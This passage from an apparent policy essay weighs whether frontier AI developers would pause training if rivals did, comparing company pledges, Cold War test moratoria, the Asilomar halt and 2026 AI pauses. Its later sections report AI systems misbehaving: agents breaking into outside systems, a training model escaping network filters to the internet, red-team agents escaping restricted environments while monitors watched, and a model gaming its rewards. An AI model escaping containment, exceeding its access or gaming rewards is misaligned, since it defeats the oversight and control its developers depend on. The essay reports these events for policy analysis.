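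OpenAI took a vaguer position four days later. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) called for an international organisation that could coordinate the leading developers, including by "slowing frontier development when needed". They did not say what OpenAI would do if such a body asked it to slow down, or while no such body exists. The first goal they listed for the company was an automated AI researcher, and they argued that OpenAI would need AI's help to make enough progress on alignment. A pause in automating research would therefore remove what OpenAI regards as a safety tool. Anthropic and OpenAI could both want a slowdown and still disagree about whether to stop automating research.

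### The employees' letter

In July, employees of the leading companies published a statement, which had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warned that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. But they asked the US government only for help with the tools, not yet for a slowdown, and they promised nothing themselves.

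Anthropic's staff signed at the highest rate. A count on 28 July found 546 signatures from Anthropic (roughly 10 per cent of its employees), 350 from OpenAI (3 per cent) and 199 from Google (2 per cent). The percentages are approximate because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed. Mowshowitz noticed that Musk's company was conspicuously missing.

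OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI said that AI might "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world would have to pace it, but did not specify what rate of progress would make this necessary. It also said that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

People signed the letter for different reasons, so the signatures are weaker evidence of readiness to pause than they appear. One OpenAI employee wrote that he was not in favour of stopping. Another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the letter played down the danger with phrases such as "may need". Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and right, since it let people sign whether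 or not they thought it was time to slow down. The ambiguity was probably good tactics, but it makes it unclear how many of the 1,224 signatories would support a pause.

Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally, so developers had to coordinate to survive. If that was true of OpenAI, the company was unwilling to stop alone in July, but it had never published the terms on which it would stop.

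### Amodei's essays and the replies

Amodei had earlier described slowing down as an option, but in September he said the industry must do it. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers could learn so much from current models.

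The Anthropic co-founder's plan had three steps. Anthropic took only the first on its own, by agreeing to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The second was to limit the pace of progress, which required coordination among companies in democracies, and Anthropic did not offer to slow down before the others. The third was to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. He did not want companies to wait for legislation, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that they "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards".

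Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would adopt such evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Hassabis also endorsed a slower pace. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

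Altman matched the one step that Anthropic had taken without conditions, which was to let in evaluators. This is slight evidence that going first can work. But letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a training run, and OpenAI may already have been considering letting them in, since Altman said the company had been discussing pacing for weeks.

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's company and the chipmaker Nvidia made a more formal commitment on 29 September, when they signed the White House accord. IANS reports that they promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee for oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies promised to take these measures whether or not the law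 required them. They did not promise to pause, and they did not make their commitments conditional on what rivals did.

On 30 November, Amodei wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", which is hard to reconcile with what his company, Anthropic, had written in June. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and developers can build it safely. If Chinese developers verifiably stopped too, as Anthropic's June condition seems to require, only the first reason would disappear. If the other two are enough to make even a mutual pause undesirable, Anthropic should no longer expect to join one. But Amodei may have meant only that a pause would be a mistake under current conditions, which would be consistent with the June statement.

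In the same sentence he added that if Anthropic ever came to doubt that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". That promise doesn't mention rivals. On its face it requires more of Anthropic than either the June statement or the revised scaling policy does. But it depends entirely on what Anthropic believes, and it includes no test that outsiders could use to tell when Anthropic should stop.

Amodei also seemed to rely less on other countries. Lifland noticed that he said little about international coordination, as though a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. Lifland's group thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If so, a promise that covers only companies in democracies could gain some time but not enough. On the same day, OpenAI made its own proposal for agreed limits, also without promising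 to pause.

### The terms side by side

The table compares the main statements. "Not stated" means that the speaker left the matter open.

| Statement | Who must act first | Which rivals count | Proof required | What would stop | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A rival, by nearing AGI | A safety-conscious project close to success | OpenAI's own judgment | OpenAI's competition with that project | No, details left to later agreements |
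| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Anthropic | None, except in an emergency | Its own assessment of its safeguards | Training of more powerful models | Only as company policy |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | Anthropic, if well ahead | Any close enough to deny it a significant lead | Its own estimate of its lead | Development it cannot make safe | Only as company policy |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | Everyone together | Every company and country | Not stated | Not stated | No, a personal opinion |
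| Anthropic, June | Developers together, once they can check on each other | Those at or near the frontier, in several countries | Verification that they have slowed or stopped | Frontier development, or part of its speed | No, an expectation |
| Employees, July | The US government | Not stated | Tools not yet built | Nothing yet | No |
| Amodei, September | Anthropic on evaluators, others jointly on pace | Companies in democracies, then other countries | Checks by evaluators inside each company | Some of the growth in capabilities | Anthropic, on evaluators only |
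| Altman, September | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, though he favours pacing | OpenAI, on evaluators only |
| Musk, September | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Possibly the release of new capabilities | No |
| Amodei, November | Anthropic | None | Anthropic's belief that AI cannot be built safely | Anthropic's development of AI | No |

Even the entries marked as binding are voluntary commitments. Written policies have a little more force than essays and posts, because a 2025 California law, SB 53, lets the state penalise a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. But the law also lets a developer drop a pledge by revising its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

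### Whether everyone's conditions could be met

The two clearest conditions, from Hassabis and Anthropic, are compatible. If every company and country verifiably paused on the same day, both would be met. But if developers wait for one another, the stricter condition can end up binding all of them.

Suppose a small company, two years behind the frontier, refuses to pause. Anthropic's condition doesn't require that company to pause. But if Google followed Hassabis's condition to the letter, it would keep training because one company had refused. Since Google is at the frontier, Anthropic's condition would then fail, and Anthropic would keep training too. A company that neither of them regards as a serious rival would have prevented the pause. The referee from the binding-offer experiments would find no group short of every developer in the world in which both conditions were met. Google could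 remove this obstacle, without giving anything up, by naming the few developers whose restraint it needs.

Anthropic's condition also covers OpenAI, which has not said when it would pause. OpenAI's old charter doesn't settle the question, because its promise to stop competing was meant to end a race by letting another developer win, rather than to pause the race. If OpenAI still followed the charter and no other developers existed, the two companies' promises could lead them to stop and restart repeatedly. OpenAI would stop competing when Anthropic got close to AGI, and Anthropic would pause when it saw that OpenAI had stopped. Anthropic would then no longer be about to succeed, so OpenAI would be free to start again, and Anthropic would have no reason to stay paused.

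Timing is less of a problem, at least in principle. Anthropic described developers "agreeing to stop under the same conditions", which would let them all stop on the same date without anyone going first. But if each developer waited for its rivals to stop before making an agreement, none would stop, as happened with the three labs that checked on one another every Monday and never paused.

Developers may also already be waiting for others to build the means of checking whether a rival has paused. Anthropic will pause only once those means exist. The employees want the US government to help build them, and OpenAI hopes to contribute to work that the government leads. But the signatories of the White House accord did not agree to build any system for verifying a pause. Anthropic's research partly avoids this problem, because it can proceed without waiting for the government or rivals.

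The statements also differ in what developers would stop doing. Suppose Anthropic halted a training run while Musk's company kept training but withheld the finished model from the public. Musk could truthfully say that he had done what he suggested in September. Anthropic would also be right to say that its own condition had not been met, because its rival's research had not slowed.

Rivals could act on a promise such as "We will start no training run above an agreed size for three months from 1 March if these four companies do the same and this evaluator confirms it." No frontier developer has published anything that specific.

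### Developers outside the promises

Mark Zuckerberg signed the White House accord for Meta, and several of Meta's senior researchers signed the July letter as individuals. Musk also signed the accord and briefly endorsed Amodei's September essay. None of this commits Meta or Musk's company to pause under any condition. But Anthropic could hardly ignore them if they kept training through a long pause.

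No Chinese developer made any of the statements in the table, though at least one, Moonshot, is surely near the frontier by ordinary standards. Their absence matters more than Meta's because Anthropic said a meaningful pause needs well-resourced labs "in multiple countries". The three American leaders could therefore agree among themselves to pause and still not meet Anthropic's condition.

A company's silence is weak evidence that it would refuse to pause, and Chinese developers have reasons to dislike the terms that American ones have suggested. The Indian Express reports that Amodei combines his call for pacing with support for restrictions on advanced chips going to China, stronger protection against theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). From Moonshot's point of view, an American is inviting it to slow down while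 also wanting to make it harder for Moonshot to catch up. Amodei would answer that only the American lead makes slowing down possible. Both views can be right, and a Chinese company might still be willing to pause on terms that let it catch up first.

The timing of Anthropic's proposal also counted against it. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed to reports that, only days before the June essay, the company had confidentially filed to go public.

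### Cheap talk and commercial interest

American critics noticed the filing too. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had recently overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI developer, at $965 billion, and said a joint pause was unlikely when three of the main developers were preparing to sell shares. Gary Marcus, a researcher and longstanding critic of the industry, called the essay a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" about an option Anthropic did not plan to take. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* also quotes David Sacks, who accused the company of warning that AI could end humanity and then racing ahead anyway.

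Others thought that Anthropic stood to gain from the pause itself. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* suggests that any market leader would want its competitors to stop trying to catch up, though it finds the company's leaders sincere because they have worried about these dangers for years. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised a similar objection to the September essay. He agreed that commercial racing was dangerous, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. Even if Amodei's concern was genuine, Karpf did not think the industry should regulate itself.

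These criticisms partly conflict. If a pause would lock in Anthropic's lead, the company has a selfish reason to keep its promise, and rivals should find the promise easier to believe. If Anthropic never means to pause, it can gain publicity from the promise but not a locked-in lead. A leading developer's commercial motive is therefore a better reason to distrust the terms it proposes for a pause than to doubt that it would pause.

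Marcus's complaint is harder to answer. The June statement was easy for Anthropic to make, because it required no action until rivals agreed and someone had built a system that does not exist. A careless company could have published the same statement. Any conditional promise is easy to make while its conditions are unmet, but a company takes more of a risk if it gives exact terms, because rivals could then accept them and force it either to stop or to break its word in public. Anthropic's statement included few such terms.

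Anthropic replies in part that a greater sacrifice, such as stopping alone, would have done little good. Amodei also wrote in November that the company had several times "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks this is true of only some occasions, and adds that outsiders cannot always tell when Anthropic had a real choice.

Past sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than an essay, but they do not show what Anthropic would do if its rivals agreed to pause. A more useful test would be to offer it terms that would put it at a disadvantage, such as a pause that let developers that are behind it keep training until they caught up.

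## Cases in which one party stopped first

Governments and scientists have sometimes stopped something dangerous before their rivals agreed to, and in 2026 two AI developers briefly halted some of their own training. The historical cases are few and were chosen in hindsight, and people are more likely to record and remember a first move that led to a treaty or a betrayal than one that nobody answered. Counting the successes therefore can't show how often going first works, but the details of each case are still useful, especially what each side could see the other doing.

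### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, but might start again if the United States and Britain did not stop too. It gave up little by stopping then, because it had just finished a long series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one. Both Western powers went on testing through the summer, and on 30 September the Soviet Union resumed.

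By then the Americans had made an offer of their own. Scientists from both sides had met in Geneva over the summer and agreed that about 170 monitoring posts on land, with some ships, could detect all but the smallest explosions. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to suspend tests for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks were due to open, if the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet Union tested two more bombs in the first days of November. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its offer, but that it would not resume testing for the time being. The Soviet tests then stopped, and none of the three countries openly tested a weapon for almost three years.

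Eisenhower's patience preserved the moratorium on nuclear testing when the Soviet Union carried out two late tests in the first week. The three imaginary labs that checked on one another every Monday stayed deadlocked because each resumed training whenever it saw a rival training. Had Eisenhower followed the same rule, the two Soviet tests would have ended the moratorium.

Nobody built the monitoring posts. Each side relied on instruments outside the other's territory. These could detect fallout, sound waves and tremors from large explosions, but could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The definition of a test was also unclear in borderline cases. American weapons scientists secretly ran dozens of experiments with a tiny nuclear yield, which their government did not count as tests.

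The moratorium rested on statements that either side could withdraw. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would test again. It began two days later and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks of the first Soviet test.

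A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet scientists must have been working on it while their diplomats were still negotiating. In a broadcast in March 1962, President Kennedy complained that the United States could not keep its best scientists working on experiments that might never take place, and he ruled out another moratorium without inspection. In a pause, the party that stays readiest to resume has an advantage. An AI developer could spend a pause collecting chips and data and planning a much larger training run to start when it ended, and rivals who monitored only training would not notice.

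Kennedy returned to a conditional promise in June 1963, but only for tests that others could easily detect. He said the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Within two months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The promise came after years of negotiation and the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened the American and Soviet governments, so the treaty can't be credited to the promise alone.

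### The Soviet halt of 1985

In July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would halt nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States joined in. It did not, but he extended the halt several times. The Americans carried out more than 20 tests in the meantime. In December 1986 the Soviet government said it would resume testing after the first American test of the new year. That test took place on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union tested on 26 February, after a break of more than 18 months.

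This was nearly the kind of provisional pause that Irving recommends to AI developers, but the United States did not join it. Doubt about Soviet conduct only partly explains why. The Reagan administration raised problems of verification and pointed out that the Soviet Union had stopped only after completing a busy series of tests. But it also held that the United States had to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons to deter attack. That reason would have applied even if every American official had been certain that Soviet testing had stopped for good. Pausing first can reassure a rival that fears being exploited, but it has much less effect on one that wants to continue regardless.

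Gorbachev did gain something from his patience. Soviet leaders had resisted foreign monitoring on their territory for decades, but in 1986 his government let American seismologists, working with a private environmental group, set up instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites. Relations were improving for many other reasons, but a party that stops and lets outsiders check produces evidence and working methods that a later agreement can use.

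The Soviet Union could wait because, although it lost a year and a half of weapons development, it kept tens of thousands of warheads, which still deterred an attack. An AI developer that stopped for 18 months while its rivals carried on would no longer be at the frontier, and its rivals would have little reason to care whether it resumed.

### Arms cuts by announcement

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its short-range nuclear weapons based on land and remove those on its surface ships and attack submarines. He also took US strategic bombers off alert. He did not require the Soviet Union to agree to anything first, but he asked it to take similar steps. Gorbachev replied eight days later with a closely matching list and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests. After the Soviet Union broke up, Boris Yeltsin confirmed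 the cuts for Russia and extended them.

Together the two countries probably took well over 10,000 warheads out of service. A treaty on that scale would normally have taken years of bargaining over definitions and inspections. Both presidents could start at once because each controlled his own forces and could describe exactly what he would remove.

The weapons had also lost most of their use. Many of the American shells and short-range missiles in Germany could reach only countries that were no longer enemies. Bush had another reason to hurry because the Soviet Union had just survived a coup attempt and its warheads were scattered across republics about to leave it. Both he and Gorbachev wanted the warheads gathered up and guarded. The situation was therefore closer to the hi-lo game, in which both players want the same result and need only a signal, than to a race that either side hoped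 to win.

Nobody arranged to check the cuts. Satellite images could show bombers standing down, but not how many artillery shells were in a bunker, and outsiders never knew how many short-range warheads the Soviet Union had started with. American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything it promised. The United States could live with that uncertainty because a few thousand hidden shells would not have given Russia a decisive advantage, whereas a hidden training run might give an AI developer one.

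Gorbachev's new halt to testing also fared better than his earlier one. In 1992 Congress imposed a moratorium on American tests over the Bush administration's objections. The Soviet offer had hardly changed since 1985, but the end of the Cold War had removed much of the American case for testing.

### The biologists' letter

The scientists who paused work on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms, were competing for discoveries rather than military power. In 1971, after colleagues warned him of the danger, the biochemist Paul Berg postponed an experiment that could have put genes from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to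 antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours.

The signatories were giving up experiments they might have done themselves. They included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique for this work, so the scientists best placed to get ahead of their rivals were asking everyone to stop. They also defined the forbidden experiments precisely enough for any laboratory to tell whether it was complying. Other work on recombinant DNA could continue.

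The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safeguards that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous, while still prohibiting a few. Berg, the halt's chief organiser, later wrote that scientists everywhere had observed it. Nobody inspected the laboratories, but a biologist who secretly ran a forbidden experiment would have gained little, since scientists win credit by publishing. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and many depended on colleagues for materials.

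AI developers can profit from an advance without publishing it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits Asilomar with doing much to keep research from getting ahead of knowledge of its risks, but argues that commercial rivals rarely show the restraint that scientific rivals can. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The case is a fair warning that competition can compromise safety, but because Boeing never stopped first, it doesn't show how a rival would have responded.

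### OpenAI's halts in 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also had early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen the barriers around its research systems and to monitor more of what its models did.

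*OpenAI paces the frontier*, from mtslive, reports that OpenAI had delayed releases before, including a seven-month wait for GPT-4, but had never announced limits on further training. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring continues to add about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports the view of Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause.

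The second halt was broader. On 20 September a model in training found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped that training run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the company then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. OpenAI said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further.

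OpenAI then set teams of agents to attack its own defences. According to OpenAI, as reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI said it did not find an easy way for agents to do this while hiding from its monitors. It resumed training on 1 October, after repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that three weeks later two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

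Neither pause tested whether rivals would follow. OpenAI did not name any developer it wanted to join or offer to stay stopped for longer if one did. The first pause lasted two weeks and was over before the public heard of it, and the length of the second depended on repairs. OpenAI's stated terms would not have changed if Google had stopped training on 25 September. The fact that nobody joined these pauses therefore does not show that a provisional pause fails.

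The halts did not cost OpenAI its place at the frontier, though without them it might have been further ahead by November.

### What the other developers did meanwhile

Four days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require one if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Axios therefore presented the companies as diverging, with OpenAI, usually the less cautious of the two, stopping. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also paused, suspending its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks after its own security incidents. Most of the work had resumed by then, though Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that some environments were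 still waiting for review or better monitoring.

The two companies' pauses probably overlapped, but neither told the public at the time. Two developers could have missed the chance to extend their pauses, even if each would gladly have done so if the other was pausing. The table shows when each company described its main interruptions of 2026.

| Developer | What it stopped | For how long | When it told the public |
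|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its reinforcement learning environments, so that it could repair them | About a month, from April | 31 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer | 18 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks after the July incidents | 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | By 27 September |
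| Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks, from November | 26 October, to investors |

Rivals could have responded in time only to the last two halts. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second halt, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post. OpenAI had probably not yet announced the halt, and a model ready for release has largely finished its training, so the release was not a refusal to follow. But OpenAI's frontier training was still stopped on 29 September, when the heads of the leading American companies signed the White House accord, and the accord did not commit any of them to join the halt.

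Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Hassabis answered Amodei's September essay by returning to his own July proposal for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, which could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. He did not commit his company to letting in evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. On the day OpenAI announced its first pause, a PYMNTS headline described Meta as speeding up (*OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*).

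A developer's product launches are weak evidence of whether it stopped training for two weeks. Google released a flagship model in November, but so did OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both paused. Likewise, new models from SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers can show that work continued over several months, but not that it continued every week. In 1958, instruments thousands of miles away could detect a large Soviet nuclear test, but outsiders know about the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic mainly because the two companies described them.

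Developers did copy each other in disclosing problems. OpenAI's account of its July incident led Anthropic to search its own records for similar cases. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, suggests that the two companies had begun competing to appear more attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. She also reports that some people in the industry attributed the pauses to the employees' July letter. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses as a first step but told her that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than case-by-case decisions.

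### Models held back from release

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it said was too dangerous for general release. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as later saying that the company held it back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI likewise cites the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of how it paces its work. Both delays were sacrifices, since a company that can't sell its best model loses revenue and gives rivals time to catch up.

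Withholding a finished model is weaker evidence that a developer would help stop the race than holding off on a training run, because a finished model can leak or help build the next one. An unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Selected partners can also use a model that the public can't, as some do with Anthropic's later Mythos 5.

METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October, estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration came from Anthropic's own use of AI. According to Anthropic, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. These figures do not isolate Mythos's contribution, but they show that a company's research can speed up a great deal in a year when it withholds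 its best model from the public for months.

A company may also delay a release for ordinary commercial reasons, such as to fix faults that would embarrass it or to sell early access to large customers. A rival can't easily tell these motives from concern about shared risk.

### Training runs held back

When OpenAI announced its August pause, it said that its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it studied how models behaved in smaller runs. In September it said it would not resume training the model that had reached the internet. Anthropic had discarded three days of training on an early version of Mythos in February because the model had learned to game its rewards. In each case the developer gave up computation it had planned or paid for because of a fault in its own models or uncertainty about how they would behave.

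Anthropic's delay of its next model is the clearest case in which a developer postponed a training run when no accident had prompted it. The delay applies to pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text and other data. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that, according to Amodei, no specific incident or concern prompted the decision. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had set up restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft.

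Six weeks is a meaningful delay in a close race. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases, so a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. But starting the run six weeks late need not set progress back by the same amount, because researchers can improve their methods in the meantime and the chips reserved for the run can do other work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei called the delays costly.

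Investors did not seem to mind the delay, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day in any case, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the delay. The rise could still give some reassurance to a board considering a short pause. But rivals might see the delay as weaker evidence of sincerity, because a less sincere company could also announce a delay that did little harm to its share price.

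The blog's main complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. The author accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month", and false statements in such a document carry legal risks.

This makes the delay hard for a rival to match. If OpenAI wanted to delay its own next run for exactly as long as Anthropic did, it would need to know how large a run Anthropic had postponed, what training had continued in the meantime, and whether the postponed run had quietly started in December. Anthropic would need to know the same about OpenAI before extending its delay in return.

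## What would let developers rely on one another

In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking every AI lab to pause large training runs for six months, and no lab did. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks this was plainly because no lab could be confident that the others would follow. The problem persists. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports that OpenAI complained on 30 November of making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs kept to comparable standards.

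A developer that is ready to pause if others do still needs evidence about them before it can act. Some obstacles to getting that evidence are beyond any company's control, but a developer could remove or reduce others by itself. Being ready to pause includes a duty to do this, so those obstacles are poor excuses for not pausing.

### What a rival can see from outside

Large training runs need buildings, electricity and chips, all of which are hard to hide. Satellites can photograph a data centre and its cooling equipment. Power companies know how much electricity it uses, chip makers know whom they supply, and listed companies have to tell investors what they spend. Rivals also notice who is hiring, who has resigned and which models come out.

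This evidence shows how much computation a developer could do, but little about what the computation is for. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* slightly overstates the difficulty for pretraining when it says that, from outside, a data centre training its own successor looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes. In pretraining, thousands of chips work in step for weeks, while customer demand rises and falls with the time of day. But outsiders would have great trouble telling reinforcement learning from serving customers, because in reinforcement learning a model also spends much of its time producing answers, which a program then grades.

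The 1963 test ban avoided this kind of problem by covering only explosions that other countries could detect from a distance. An AI pause based on the same principle would have to limit chips or data centres, which would reduce service to customers as well as training.

An inspector with access to the company can check much more than an outside observer can. A developer could keep a secure record of every large job its chips run, and the inspector could pick jobs at random and repeat parts of them to see whether the record is accurate. If 5 per cent of the jobs belonged to a secret training run, an inspector who checked 60 jobs would miss the run only about 5 per cent of the time. The method fails if the run uses chips the inspector doesn't know about, but chip purchases and electricity use can reveal an undeclared data centre.

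A developer does not need its rivals' permission to start keeping such records. If it has none when they offer to pause, it will not be able to prove that it has stopped.

### Evaluators with a desk and a badge

In September Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to embed outside evaluators in their companies. Amodei called this the key step in making any promise about pacing verifiable, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside some banks. The Los Angeles Times reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

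Anthropic has begun such an arrangement with the nonprofit METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which reviews the risk from biological and chemical weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

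*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, posted on uncutnews.ch, says that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers. As a result, METR concluded, the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal.

Checking a pause should cause less trouble of this kind. METR was trying to judge how fast research was accelerating, which required figures that would be valuable to any competitor. To confirm a pause, an evaluator only has to report whether any training run exceeded the agreed size, which reveals very little. METR saw data on Anthropic's pretraining, its reinforcement learning and the computing power each used, which is most of what the check requires. A dishonest company might still disguise training as work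 for customers, whose data METR can't see. Evaluators could make that harder by measuring how much computing power customers use, without reading what they write.

A rival may also doubt the evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and CNA cites an earlier Reuters report that both companies sought significant control over what those evaluators could publish. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that until the companies make firm commitments public, outside auditing remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled". Developers could address much of this doubt by letting rivals help choose the evaluators and paying the evaluators from a common fund.

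METR's presence at Anthropic mostly informs other companies about Anthropic, which learns about OpenAI only if someone does the same job there. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, notes that OpenAI has announced at least some form of embedded evaluators. The White House accord covers more companies, since all its signatories, including Google and Meta, promised to use an outside auditor. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that these auditors will assess whether safeguards work as intended. Any signatory could also, without a new law, ask its auditor to confirm publicly which large training runs the company has stopped.

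An evaluator with staff in several companies could also act as the referee in the experiments on binding offers did. Developers would give it their terms in confidence, and it would announce a pause only if it found a large enough group with compatible terms. METR has already examined internal systems at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Stopping when somebody's model fails a test

An evaluator needs a definition of what has to stop, and when. *Coordinated Pausing* supplied one in 2023 with a scheme of five steps:

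1. Developers or outside organisations test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure, either directly, through a public announcement or from a shared auditor, and stop the same activities.
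4. During the pause, the developer secures the model against theft and works out why it failed and how to make it safer.
5. Work resumes when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

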